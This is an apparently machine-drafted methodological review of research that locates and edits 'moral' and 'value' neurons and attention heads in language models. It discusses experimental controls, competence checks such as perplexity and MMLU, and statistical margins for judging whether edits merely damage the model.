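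According to COAI's *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a blog post drawn from the paper, a neuron counts as moral if it is more active on the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs and the difference in activation exceeds a small threshold, typically 0.005. This rule is lenient because, with 40 pairs per dimension, a neuron that responds at random would reach 60% about 13% of the time and 55% about 32% of the time. The threshold on the activation difference removes some of these neurons, but probably not all.

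The researchers then set the selected neurons to zero and scored the model's replies with a probe that separates moral from neutral text. In some models, silencing the care neurons made replies less empathetic, and raising their activation sometimes had the opposite effect. Silencing also affected grammar and neutral text in a few experiments. Some sanctity neurons overlapped with neurons for punctuation or sentence structure, and strong edits to them made the writing less coherent.

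The probe makes this side effect hard to distinguish from a change in moral judgment, because a vague or broken reply may look more neutral even if the model's judgment has not changed. The neutral statements are also a weak control because they differ from the moral ones in topic and vocabulary and don't require the model to judge anyone. A neuron that responds to every judgment of conduct, including those about table manners, would look like a moral neuron in this comparison.

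Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, obtained a more striking result with a similar control. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". In two late layers, they nudged the neurons whose activations differed most between the two prompts. With five neurons per layer, the nudge moved the model's preference between approving and disapproving words in the intended direction on all 284 pairs, and the opposite nudge reversed the effect. In a separate test that edited ten whole layers, all 852 outputs on neutral prompts about topics like weather and geography stayed the same.

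Both figures are less informative than they look. Liga and Yu chose which direction to nudge each neuron by first testing it on the same pair, so many neurons with some influence on the answer could succeed. They had not yet run the edit with random directions. They also used a more sensitive measure for moral prompts than for neutral ones. On moral prompts, a shift of about 0.04 in the difference between two word scores met their threshold. On neutral prompts, the edit counted only if it changed the text, and it takes a strong push to stop a model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They applied the edit to neutral prompts through a mask that they did not use on moral prompts.

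### Moral judgments beside other judgments

Liga and Yu addressed the main weakness a year later in a paper with Matteo Magnini, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). They compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. They consider three things that a supposedly moral component might respond to: moral content, the judgment of conduct by any standard, and the word "morally" in the prompt.

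The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase describing a better thing than the other. Five people who did not know the intended categories judged which phrase was better in each of 242 pairs and rated, from 0 to 3, how much each standard accounted for the difference. The researchers kept 227 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Number | Better phrase | Worse phrase |
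|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting it |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming the hedges of a historic mansion | Hacking them |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting it |
| Descriptive | 40 | A good thing or situation | A worse one |

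The moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the 107 pairs about the other four standards. The main tests put each phrase into two prompts that are identical except that one ends in "is morally" and the other in "is". A phrase's score in each prompt is the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The gap for a pair is the better phrase's score minus the worse one's.

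The 14 models were base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, Liga and colleagues had already used a separate set of moral pairs to find ten attention heads with unusually large effects on moral answers. On the new pairs, they copied each head's output from the better phrase to the worse one and measured the change in the score. They then calculated the head's share of the total for that pair:

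share = size of the head's effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

If the ten heads carried moral content, their combined share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other standards. The ratio of the share on moral pairs to the share on other pairs was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Even without "morally", the heads' share was four to five times that of ten random heads, so they were not just detecting that word.

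Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages removed 23% of the moral gap with "morally" in the prompt and 18% without it. For the other standards, it removed 28% and 21%. The models evidently rely on these heads for moral answers, and at least as much for answers about manners, prudence, taste and evidence.

Liga and colleagues also tested the heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two groups by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. Every ETHICS scenario is moral, so this result cannot show whether the heads are specific to morality, though a study that ran only this test could easily have reported a moral mechanism. The models also still ranked the scenarios well. With "morally" in the prompt, the chance that an acceptable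 scenario scored above an unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%.

The mechanism seems to extend beyond judging conduct. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence.

The results depend partly on how the model answers. When models chose between the two phrases by naming option A or B, removing the heads reduced the moral gap by 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. However, the effect exceeded that of all 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models. Value questionnaires also require a label, and labels such as "like me" don't express approval, so a general evaluation mechanism may affect free-form advice more than questionnaire ratings.

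### The neuron test

Attention heads mainly move information between tokens, so the neurons might still separate morality from other standards. In each layer, Liga and colleagues chose the 25 neurons whose share of the layer's response differed most between moral pairs and pairs about other standards. This gave 200 to 900 neurons per model, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the total. They chose the neurons using half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

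In the test, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages at the last token of the prompt. They did the same to ten random sets of neurons with similar activity and subtracted the average effect of those sets. The table gives the remaining change in the gap for prompts without "morally". A negative number means the model distinguished less strongly between the better and worse phrases.

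| Model | Moral pairs | Pairs about other standards | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9% | −1% | +1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8% | −2% | +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | 0% | +1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9% | +1% | +1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −4% | −4% | +4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +7% | 0% | −3% |
| Gemma-2B | +13% | +1% | +4% |
| Gemma-2B-Instruct | −5% | +3% | −2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −7% | −8% | −3% |
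| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1% | +1% | −1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +12% | +3% | +1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2% | −2% | −4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | +7% | +1% | −2% |

Only the first four models show a fall that meets the researchers' criterion for being specific to moral pairs. When the prompt includes "morally", only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct meets the criterion, with a fall of 3%.

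Averaged over all 14 models, the moral gap shrank by 0.5%, about as much as the gap for other standards did. But the average absolute change was 6.5% for moral pairs and 2.0% for the others. The selected neurons seem to matter more for moral answers, but their usual activity strengthens the preference for the better phrase in some models and weakens it in others. Some of the larger changes may also be noise. These results are weak evidence that models in general have neurons that produce moral judgment.

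Further pairs suggest that even the specific effect in the Llama models depends mostly on the topic of the phrase. The researchers wrote "twins" that keep the scenario but change who suffers the consequences. For example, a driver fails to fasten either a child's seatbelt (moral) or their own (prudential). When the researchers replaced the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the gap shrank by 5.9% for the moral twin and 5.4% for the prudential one. The larger Llama-3.2-3B showed falls of 4.5% for the moral twin and 3.8% for the other. The reduction was clearly larger for the moral twin only in the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, by one to two percentage points.

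Other neurons had larger effects on moral answers, even though the researchers selected them without using any moral pairs. They chose neurons that shifted consistently when the better phrase about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence was changed to the worse one. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the 25 most consistent neurons per layer in Llama-3.2-1B reduced the moral gap by 15% and the gap for other standards by 11%. Replacing these neurons reduced both gaps in ten of the 14 models. The pattern was less regular without "morally", and the moral gap grew by 12% and 15% in the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

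The neuron test replaced activations only at the last token, so it could miss a neuron that detects cruelty at the word "mocking" and passes this information on through attention before the edit. A value study should repeat the test with edits at every token of the portrait.

### Three ways to overstate specificity

Comparing a component's raw effects on two kinds of prompt can be misleading. When Liga and colleagues first compared moral pairs with descriptive ones, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. Averaged over all heads, the effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs. Almost any head would have seemed specific to moral content, so the researchers compared shares instead of raw effects.

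The same problem could arise with portraits. Suppose candidate neurons change a benevolence rating by 0.6 and the rating of a non-value item by 0.3, while an average set changes them by 0.02 and 0.01. Both sets change the benevolence rating twice as much as the non-value rating. The candidates have 30 times the average effect on both items, which is evidence that they are influential but not that they are specific to values.

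Control prompts with a different form also make the effect look more specific to moral content than it is. The descriptive controls ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own answer words. When the researchers instead compared moral pairs with pairs about other standards that shared the ending "is morally" and the same answer words, the ratio of average effects fell from 2.25 to 1.03. Most of the apparent moral effect had therefore come from something other than moral content, but this comparison cannot separate the contributions of the ending, the answer words and the descriptive subject matter.

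Testing components on the pairs used to select them makes them look more specific than they are. In an early analysis of the models' internal features, accounting for the selection reduced one specificity ratio from about 18 to 1.9 and another from about 20 to 1.5. Testing on separate pairs removes the advantage due to chance, but heads chosen on moral pairs may still have slightly larger effects on new moral pairs than on other pairs, because the effects for any two groups of pairs are spread somewhat differently across heads.

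Liga and colleagues therefore also selected heads using pairs about other standards. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on new moral pairs as on pairs about other standards. For heads chosen on the other pairs, the share was 1.01 times as large on pairs about other standards as on moral pairs. These factors are nearly equal, which suggests that the small moral advantage comes from the selection.

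### Controls for value neurons

The most direct control for value neurons is to replace their activations with those from another portrait that is as similar as possible. One portrait might describe a woman who thinks it is important to look after her friends, and the other a woman who thinks it is important to ignore their problems. A second pair should require an evaluation without involving benevolence, such as a person who checks facts before repeating them and one who does not.

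Suppose the model rates the caring portrait 5.4 and the uncaring one 1.8, a gap of 3.6. Replacing the candidate neurons' activations on the caring portrait with those from the uncaring one lowers its rating by 0.9, or 25% of the gap. The fact-checking portraits have a gap of 2.4, and the same replacement lowers the higher rating by 0.6, also 25%. The raw effect is 1.5 times as large for caring, but the neurons account for the same share of both gaps. If the fact-checking rating had fallen by only 0.1, or about 4% of its gap, the case for a specific effect would be much stronger.

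Different explanations predict different results:

| What the neurons supply | Set to zero on the caring portrait | Activations from the uncaring portrait | Same exchange for fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant that every rating needs | Rating changes | No change | No change |
| General approval or disapproval | Rating changes | Rating falls | Rating falls |
| A response to one word in the caring portrait | Rating changes | Rating falls | No change |
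| Concern for other people | Rating changes | Rating falls | Little change |

Zero ablation cannot distinguish between any of these explanations. Researchers can test for the constant by swapping activations between the caring and uncaring portraits, and for general approval by repeating the swap with the fact-checking portraits. They can also substitute activations from a third portrait, equally well rated but about an unrelated subject, to measure how much of an effect comes from disruption alone.

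The second control is to run the whole selection procedure on a contrast unrelated to the value. For ValueLocate, researchers could replace the descriptions of generous and selfish people with descriptions of people who are careful or careless with facts. They would keep the same thresholds, edit the same number of neurons by a similar amount, and measure benevolence again. If editing these neurons changes benevolence as much as editing the candidates does, the procedure has probably found neurons for judging or describing people in general.

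A procedure that finds neurons for one contrast can often find them for others. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied a search for "knowledge neurons" to grammar. The search identified three neurons in BERT, an early language model, for the rule that words such as "himself" and "herself" must match the gender of the person they refer to. Finding neurons for a value is therefore weak evidence that those neurons are specific to it.

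The comparison can also support a claim of specificity. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that the neurons that mattered most for grammatical agreement had almost no overlap with those for common word pairs or plausible meanings. Researchers studying values should compare the neurons' effects as well as the lists of neurons, since two different sets can produce the same answer.

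If the lists overlap, researchers can remove the shared neurons and repeat the edit. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) did this for neurons linked to cultures, removing those also linked to languages. Silencing the remaining neurons produced about 76% of the effect of silencing all the culture neurons, measured by how much worse the models predicted text about the culture. The same test for benevolence, leaving out neurons that also respond to carefulness, would be much more informative than a comparison with random neurons.

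Su and colleagues came close to this control when they edited neurons identified by methods designed for facts, questions or tasks. These edits produced about three-quarters or more of ValueLocate's effect. But they changed the method along with the contrast. Changing only the contrast would show how much of the effect depends on using value descriptions.

Researchers can instead keep the candidate neurons and change the questions. Some questions should use the same six labels without asking about a value, such as how much a described tool resembles a hammer. Others should ask the model to approve or disapprove of something unrelated to benevolence, such as the quality of an argument. An effect on the hammer question suggests that the neurons influence how the model handles the rating task, while an effect on only the argument question suggests that they influence evaluation in general.

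Liga and colleagues used a similar control for the choice between two phrases. They kept the same options but asked the model which one contained a given word. Removing the heads reduced the gap by 7% in this task, compared with 5% for random heads, and by 24% when the model chose the better phrase. In most models, then, reading and naming options does not explain the effect on choices. In Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, however, removing the heads eliminated the whole gap in both tasks.

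Cue words need their own control because they can account for nearly all of an apparent response to value content. Liga and colleagues examined features, which are directions that a separately trained network uses to describe a model's internal state. In Llama-3.2-1B, they took 91 features that had distinguished moral from neutral prompts and exchanged the prompts' last words:

| Prompt | Average activation of the features |
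|---|---|
| Moral phrase + "is morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral phrase + "is typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrase in its original form | 0.001 |
| Neutral phrase + "is morally" | 0.096 |

The features respond mainly to the word "morally", and the phrase makes a smaller difference. For benevolence, researchers can write portraits that convey concern for others without using "care", "help" or "kind". They can also write sentences that use these words where no one shows concern, such as one about the care label on a jumper. A neuron that represents benevolence should respond to the portraits but not to these sentences, and silencing it should change ratings even without the cue words.

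Few studies meet this standard. Liga and colleagues list seven earlier studies of moral or value-related components, including one by Su and colleagues and one by Schacht and Lanquillon. Only one of the seven compares moral content with another kind of norm.

### A shared mechanism can still matter for values

One could object that these controls are too strict. If a model uses the same neurons to judge cruelty and bad manners, its judgments of cruelty still depend on them, and silencing them could change its advice about people in trouble. The ETHICS result supports this objection, because removing general evaluation heads weakened the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable acts far more than removing random heads did.

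Liga and colleagues also note that psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or use a general capacity for evaluation. A language model may express many of its values through a mechanism that it also uses for other judgments. Requiring that value neurons have no effect on any other judgment would rule out this possibility in advance.

The objection is sound about whether the neurons matter, but it does not justify naming them after one value. Su and colleagues describe their edits as "establishing causal relationships between neurons and value representations". Their comparison with random neurons supports a causal effect on answers about values, but it cannot show that the neurons represent self-transcendence in particular.

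The name matters in practice when someone amplifies the neurons. Liga and colleagues calculated the average difference in the residual stream between better and worse phrases and added it to the stream in all 14 models. The score rose for both phrases in a pair, by 40% to 240% of the original gap between them. Approval rose for both comforting a crying child and mocking one, so the change could look like increased benevolence on a questionnaire even though the models had not become more benevolent.

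The information that the shared mechanism receives may still include content specific to a value. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the 14 models gave the highest probability to the human raters' answer for 81% to 92% of prompts. In eight smaller models, the researchers removed, reversed or exchanged a direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this reduced the gap specifically for moral pairs, usually by 2% to 11%.

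Effects of this size are easy to miss because a search that ranks neurons by how much they change the answer will tend to return general evaluation neurons first. A neuron that distinguishes benevolence from other reasons for approval may rank much lower.

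## Checking general competence

An effect can pass every test of value content and still come from damage to the model's abilities. Suppose that silencing 50 neurons leaves a model unable to understand sentences about caring for others but still able to understand sentences about checking facts. Its ratings of portraits of caring people would change and its ratings of portraits of people who check facts would not, so the effect would look specific to benevolence. But the changed ratings would not measure how much the model resembles the people described, because it would have misread their portraits.

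Competence checks test whether silencing or amplifying neurons has damaged the model's abilities. The common checks are general and take little compute, but they can miss damage to the few steps needed to answer a questionnaire.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gives to the N tokens of a text, each time before it reads the token, then:

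perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text, its perplexity on that text is 2.8. If an edit lowers only the last probability, to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it is good at detecting broad damage to grammar, vocabulary or the use of context, but it can hide damage that affects only a few tokens. For example, an edit might lower the probability of the right label from 0.8 to 0.1 on each of 40 questionnaire answers in a 10,000-token text and change nothing else. The questionnaire would then be useless, yet perplexity would rise only from 12.0 to 12.1. Ordinary test texts, such as encyclopedia articles, contain no questionnaire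 ratings, so their perplexity would not reveal this damage.

Perplexity can also rise without any loss of ability. If amplifying benevolence neurons shifts a model's predictions toward warmer language, its perplexity on a dry news report will rise, even if its comprehension of the report is unchanged.

### Knowledge tests and fluency ratings

MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and school mathematics. To do well, a model has to understand each question, recall or work out the answer, and pick the matching letter. A large fall in the MMLU score is therefore a strong sign of damage, but a small fall is harder to interpret because a model that has lost some knowledge of chemistry can still understand a portrait of a loyal friend.

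A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out damage either. With one of Ji and colleagues' random sets, the model kept its MMLU score but lost much of its ability in mathematics. Researchers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, so a model can get credit even if it would write something else. MMLU also has no questions that require a rating on a scale or a comparison with oneself.

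Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each answer was fluent, and more than 97% of Llama-3-8B's answers under NeVA passed for every value. Their prompt tells the judge to consider only grammar and to ignore logic and completeness, so a grammatical answer to the wrong question would pass.

One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The edited model is asked whether David should help a friend move house if it means missing a weekend away with his partner. It replies "Of course!", calls helping a friend selfless, and explains how to pack boxes and rent a truck. The printed part of the answer never mentions the partner. The model may now put friendship first, or it may have lost track of half the question, but the answer counts as a success for benevolence in both cases. A narrow loss of comprehension could therefore raise the value score and leave fluency at 100%.

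Judges of grammar can also overlook repetition. Han and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a model's replies that are distinct. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 0.34 when they added the prompted value vectors to the residual stream, and 0.20 when they added only the part of those vectors that the intrinsic vectors lack. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to a narrower set of value-related words, but repeating whole sentences would also lower the share. The share did not fall this low when they amplified neurons, ranging from 0.39 to 0.44.

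### Tests built like the questionnaire

The most relevant checks require the same steps as the questionnaire but have known answers. For example, researchers can show the model each portrait with definitions of the ten values and ask which value the portrait describes. They can score the portraits for the target value separately. In the opening example, the edited model would still recognise portraits about power and tradition but not those about caring. Questionnaires have only a few portraits for each value, so this test also needs paraphrases of them.

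Naming a value requires knowledge of it, while the rating is supposed to reflect how much the model prioritises it. A ruthless person can usually tell that a portrait describes a kind person. If an edit lowers both the benevolence rating and the ability to recognise benevolence, the lower rating cannot count as a change in priorities. The same distinction applies to Harada and Hamada's trait-naming task, where a model that names extraversion after reading a statement about agreeableness has misread the statement rather than become more extraverted.

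The other check uses factual items on the same six-point scale. The prompt might describe the model as a nurse in Lyon who works nights, has two sons and cycles to work. The model then rates portraits from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait describes a night nurse with two sons, another describes a retired pilot without children, and others share some of the facts. As in the PVQ, the model has to read a portrait, compare it with a description of itself and choose a label, but no item involves a value.

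We can use these answers to estimate the two quantities in the mixture model: L, the share of answers that no longer depend on the portrait, and c, the average rating among those answers. Suppose the edit lowers the average rating of matching portraits from 5.8 to 5.0 and raises that of non-matching ones from 1.2 to 2.0. The gap between them shrinks from 4.6 to 3.0, so L is 1 − 3.0/4.6, or about 35%, and c is 3.5. The same damage would lower a benevolence score of 5.4 to about 4.7. If the observed score is 4.4, damage explains roughly two-thirds of the one-point fall.

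Estimating the damage from factual items has an advantage over using the line through the scores for non-target values, because an edit might genuinely change some of those values. Factual items can still underestimate the damage if value portraits are harder to read than facts about jobs and children, so the two kinds of item should have similar length and grammar.

For free-form answers, the equivalent is to ask the edited model to list the options in a dilemma and say who would lose out under each. If the model still identifies the partner's disappointment but advises David to help his friend, it has made a choice rather than overlooked the conflict. The main experiments on value neurons instead use MMLU, ratings of the writing, or both, which are less closely related to the task.

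### Amplification up to a five-point loss

Han and colleagues used competence to limit how strongly they edited a model. PVQ scores rose with the amplification factor while MMLU scores fell, so they tried factors from 1 to 10 and chose the highest one that lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 points. That factor was 7 for Qwen2.5-7B. They used a factor of 2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The table shows how much amplification changed the PVQ score for the target value, averaged over the ten values. Han and colleagues selected the neurons from English replies and tested them in five languages. The rows separate neurons shared by the intrinsic and prompted mechanisms from those unique to one mechanism.

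| Model and neurons | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared | +1.28 | +0.91 | +1.85 | +1.65 | +1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic-only | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.78 | +1.03 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted-only | +0.66 | +0.66 | +1.03 | +1.12 | +0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shared | +1.07 | +0.97 | +0.83 | +0.58 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, intrinsic-only | +0.43 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +0.39 | +0.15 |
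| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted-only | +0.59 | +0.82 | +0.94 | +0.59 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shared | +0.34 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, intrinsic-only | +0.35 | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.15 | −1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted-only | +0.39 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.32 | −1.40 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared neurons had by far the largest effect in every language. Han and colleagues also found that amplifying either shared or unique neurons made replies to dilemmas express the target value more, and the gains were often larger for the shared ones. This result makes it less likely that the edit merely made the model prefer the answer "very much like me". The prompted-only components also strengthen instruction following in general, so some of the +0.66 may have little to do with the value itself.

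To estimate how much of the +1.28 a 5-point loss on MMLU could explain, we can convert the loss into a share of answers that became guesses. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right, so if an edit turns a share L of the answers into guesses, the score falls by L times the difference between the original accuracy and 25%. Yang and colleagues measured 72.6% for the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, so a 5-point fall means L is 5/47.6, or about 11%.

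If the same share of PVQ answers stopped depending on the portrait, random ratings would raise this model's average target score from 2.92 by only 0.06 points, and a fallback to "very much like me" would raise it by 0.32. To produce the whole +1.28, the edit would have to turn 42% of the answers into "very much like me". The MMLU limit is therefore evidence that damage does not explain the result for shared neurons in English. It is weaker evidence for the prompted-only neurons, where damage could account for up to half of the effect. The +0.03 for intrinsic-only neurons is too small to need an explanation.

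This reasoning assumes that the edit harms the questionnaire no more than it harms MMLU. Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows that steering can weaken a model's ability to keep to a format. They shifted the residual stream along the average difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors, then tested simple instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or limiting punctuation. At a strength of 4, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 21% to 9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but barely changed in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures do not carry over to amplified neurons, because the edit changed the whole stream. But answering a questionnaire depends on keeping to a format, and MMLU is a poor test of that ability.

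The same allowance also permits more damage in a weaker model. Yang and colleagues measured 49.2% for Llama-2-13B. From that score, a 5-point fall corresponds to guessing on 21% of the questions, twice the share in Qwen2.5-7B. A limit on L would allow the same damage in strong and weak models.

MMLU's questions are also only in English, so it could easily miss the apparent damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers in Korean. Running the competence test in each language of the questionnaire would show how much competence the model loses in its weakest languages.

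The comparison includes only neurons selected for their alignment with value vectors, so it lacks the obvious control of amplifying random neurons by the same factor. The intrinsic-only neurons partly fill this gap, because their near-zero effect in English shows that multiplying activations by 7 doesn't automatically raise Qwen2.5-7B's score. In French, however, amplifying the same neurons raised the score by 1.03 points, and amplifying random neurons might have done so too. The three sets may also differ in size, in typical activation and in how much amplifying them lowers the MMLU score. If amplifying the shared neurons lowered it by 4 points and amplifying the intrinsic-only ones lowered it by half a point, the sets would differ in their effect on general competence as well as in their relation to the value.

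### What an average over ten values can hide

Yang and colleagues report MMLU scores for NeVA and several other methods of promoting a value, averaging each method's scores over edits for all ten values. Among the other methods, ConVA and CAA add a direction to the residual stream, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.7% | 49.2% | 72.6% |
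| NeVA | 64.1% | 49.1% | 72.8% |
| ConVA | 64.1% | 49.9% | 72.3% |
| CAA | 65.0% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.0% | 47.2% | 70.2% |

NeVA's average loss is at most 1.6 points, which is small for an edit to thousands of neurons. Under the guessing formula, this loss corresponds to an L of 4% in Llama-3-8B. Damage this small could not explain the rise in the share of answers favouring achievement from 6% to 52%.

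But Yang and colleagues would also get an average of 64.1% if nine of the ten edits left the score unchanged and the tenth lowered it by 16 points. For that one value, L would be 39%, and its results would be close to worthless. The edits do vary in strength. In Llama-2-13B, for example, those for power, security and tradition change 4% of the neurons per layer, and most of the others change 3%. The average of 72.8% in Qwen2.5-7B could likewise combine a few gains with a few losses. Ten separate scores per model would show the effect of each edit, and the researchers must already have them to calculate the average.

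Su and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they evaluated only value orientation, not fluency, coherence, factual accuracy or logical reasoning. They chose their 3% threshold using text-quality scores from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Quality improved as they raised the threshold and edited fewer neurons, then levelled off at 3%, so the edit harmed the writing at lower thresholds.

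The intervention may also have harmed reasoning at the chosen threshold. The judge was told to rate clarity, spelling and grammar and to ignore accuracy, so its rating cannot show whether this happened. This gap matters most for the situational questions, which describe complicated dilemmas in 100 words or more. A model that can no longer handle several considerations at once may give simpler, more one-sided advice, and a judge may read that as a stronger value.

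### Perplexity on related and unrelated text

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* makes better use of perplexity by measuring it separately on text from six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each culture, the researchers found neurons that are active mostly on its text, such as proverbs, survey statements about values, and literature. They set these neurons to zero and measured perplexity on 100,000 held-out tokens from each culture. In all four models, perplexity rose mainly on text from the matching culture and changed very little on the rest. Silencing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on perplexity for any culture.

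Broad damage should raise perplexity everywhere, so this pattern is good evidence against it. The pattern is weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to culture, because text from different cultures is largely in different languages. The researchers removed the neurons that their method linked to a language, but neurons just below its cut-off may remain. Silencing those would raise perplexity on Persian proverbs and also on a Persian chemistry textbook. Testing text in the same language without cultural content would separate the effects of culture and language. The researchers also say that future work should test the models' behaviour as well as perplexity.

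For values, the equivalent is to measure perplexity on text about caring for others, text about other values, and text without value content. If perplexity rose only on the first, that would rule out broad damage, but the model could still have lost its understanding of caring for others.

Pairs of sentences can help distinguish a change in values from a loss of competence. One sentence might end with a woman staying to help her injured neighbour, and the other with her walking away. If silencing the neurons makes the model less benevolent, the kind ending should become less probable and the unkind one more probable when the model describes what it would do itself. If silencing instead impairs the model's knowledge of the subject, both endings should become less probable.

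### A margin of acceptable loss

To show that an edit is harmless, researchers may report no significant difference in the model's competence before and after it. A smaller test makes this result easier to get because it can miss a large loss.

The edited and unedited models answer the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers change. Let a be the share of questions that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right. The loss is a − b, and with n questions its standard error is:

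√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

Two imagined tests show why significance is the wrong criterion:

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 7 | 8 points | −1 to 17 points |
| 14,000 | 490 | 350 | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 points |

The first loss is not statistically significant but could be as large as 17 points, while the second is highly significant but almost certainly harmless. A better rule comes from medical trials designed to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Researchers decide before the test how much loss they will accept, and call competence preserved only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the second edit passes and the first fails.

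Researchers should set the margin based on the effect their study claims. Suppose a benevolence score falls from 5.4 to 4.4, and they want to be sure that damage explains no more than 0.2 of that drop. In the worst case, every empty answer is "not like me at all", which is 4.4 points below the original score. L, the share of answers that damage makes empty, can then be at most 0.2/4.4, or about 4.5%. Now suppose the model was right 95% of the time on factual items that use the same six labels equally often. One empty answer in six would be right by chance, so at that L accuracy would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, which is the margin for that test.

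Han and colleagues' 5-point limit resembles such a margin, but they use it to find the strongest edit that stays within it, so their edits are probably close to the limit. A study meant to rule out damage would use the weakest edit that still clearly affects the value, and would apply the margin to each value and language separately.

### Random sets that do equal damage

Even a small permitted loss of competence could change a score. To measure this effect, researchers compare the candidates with random neurons that reduce competence by the same amount, rather than with the same number of random neurons.

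In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why this comparison is needed. They studied how well the internal states of six language models predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Setting to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most across the three languages reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. This would naturally suggest that these parameters perform computations that resemble those of the brain.

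However, the same edit raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 150,000, so the edited model's internal states could hardly have predicted anything related to language.

Cui and colleagues ran a control that removed random parameters. They also point out that the losses in prediction accuracy were concentrated in brain areas that process language. But the intact models had predicted those areas best, so general damage would have had the most room to lower accuracy there, just as it lowers high value scores the most. Cui and colleagues accept that these arguments do not fully settle the issue. They recommend varying the size of the edit and adding controls that remove different parameters while keeping the loss in language modelling constant, but they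 did not run these controls.

For value neurons, the comparison could work as follows. The researchers silence the candidates and measure perplexity on ordinary text. They then draw random neurons from the same layers and keep adding more until perplexity reaches the same level. They repeat this with many random sets and give the questionnaire to each edited model. Imagine these results:

| Neurons silenced | Perplexity | Benevolence score |
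|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| 50 candidates | 12.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 random neurons | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| 6,000 random neurons | 12.6 | 4.7 |

The candidates appear to lower benevolence by a full point when compared with 50 random neurons, but they lower it by only 0.3 when compared with random neurons that do equal damage. The empirical p-value is calculated as before, except that the random sets are matched by damage instead of by number of neurons.

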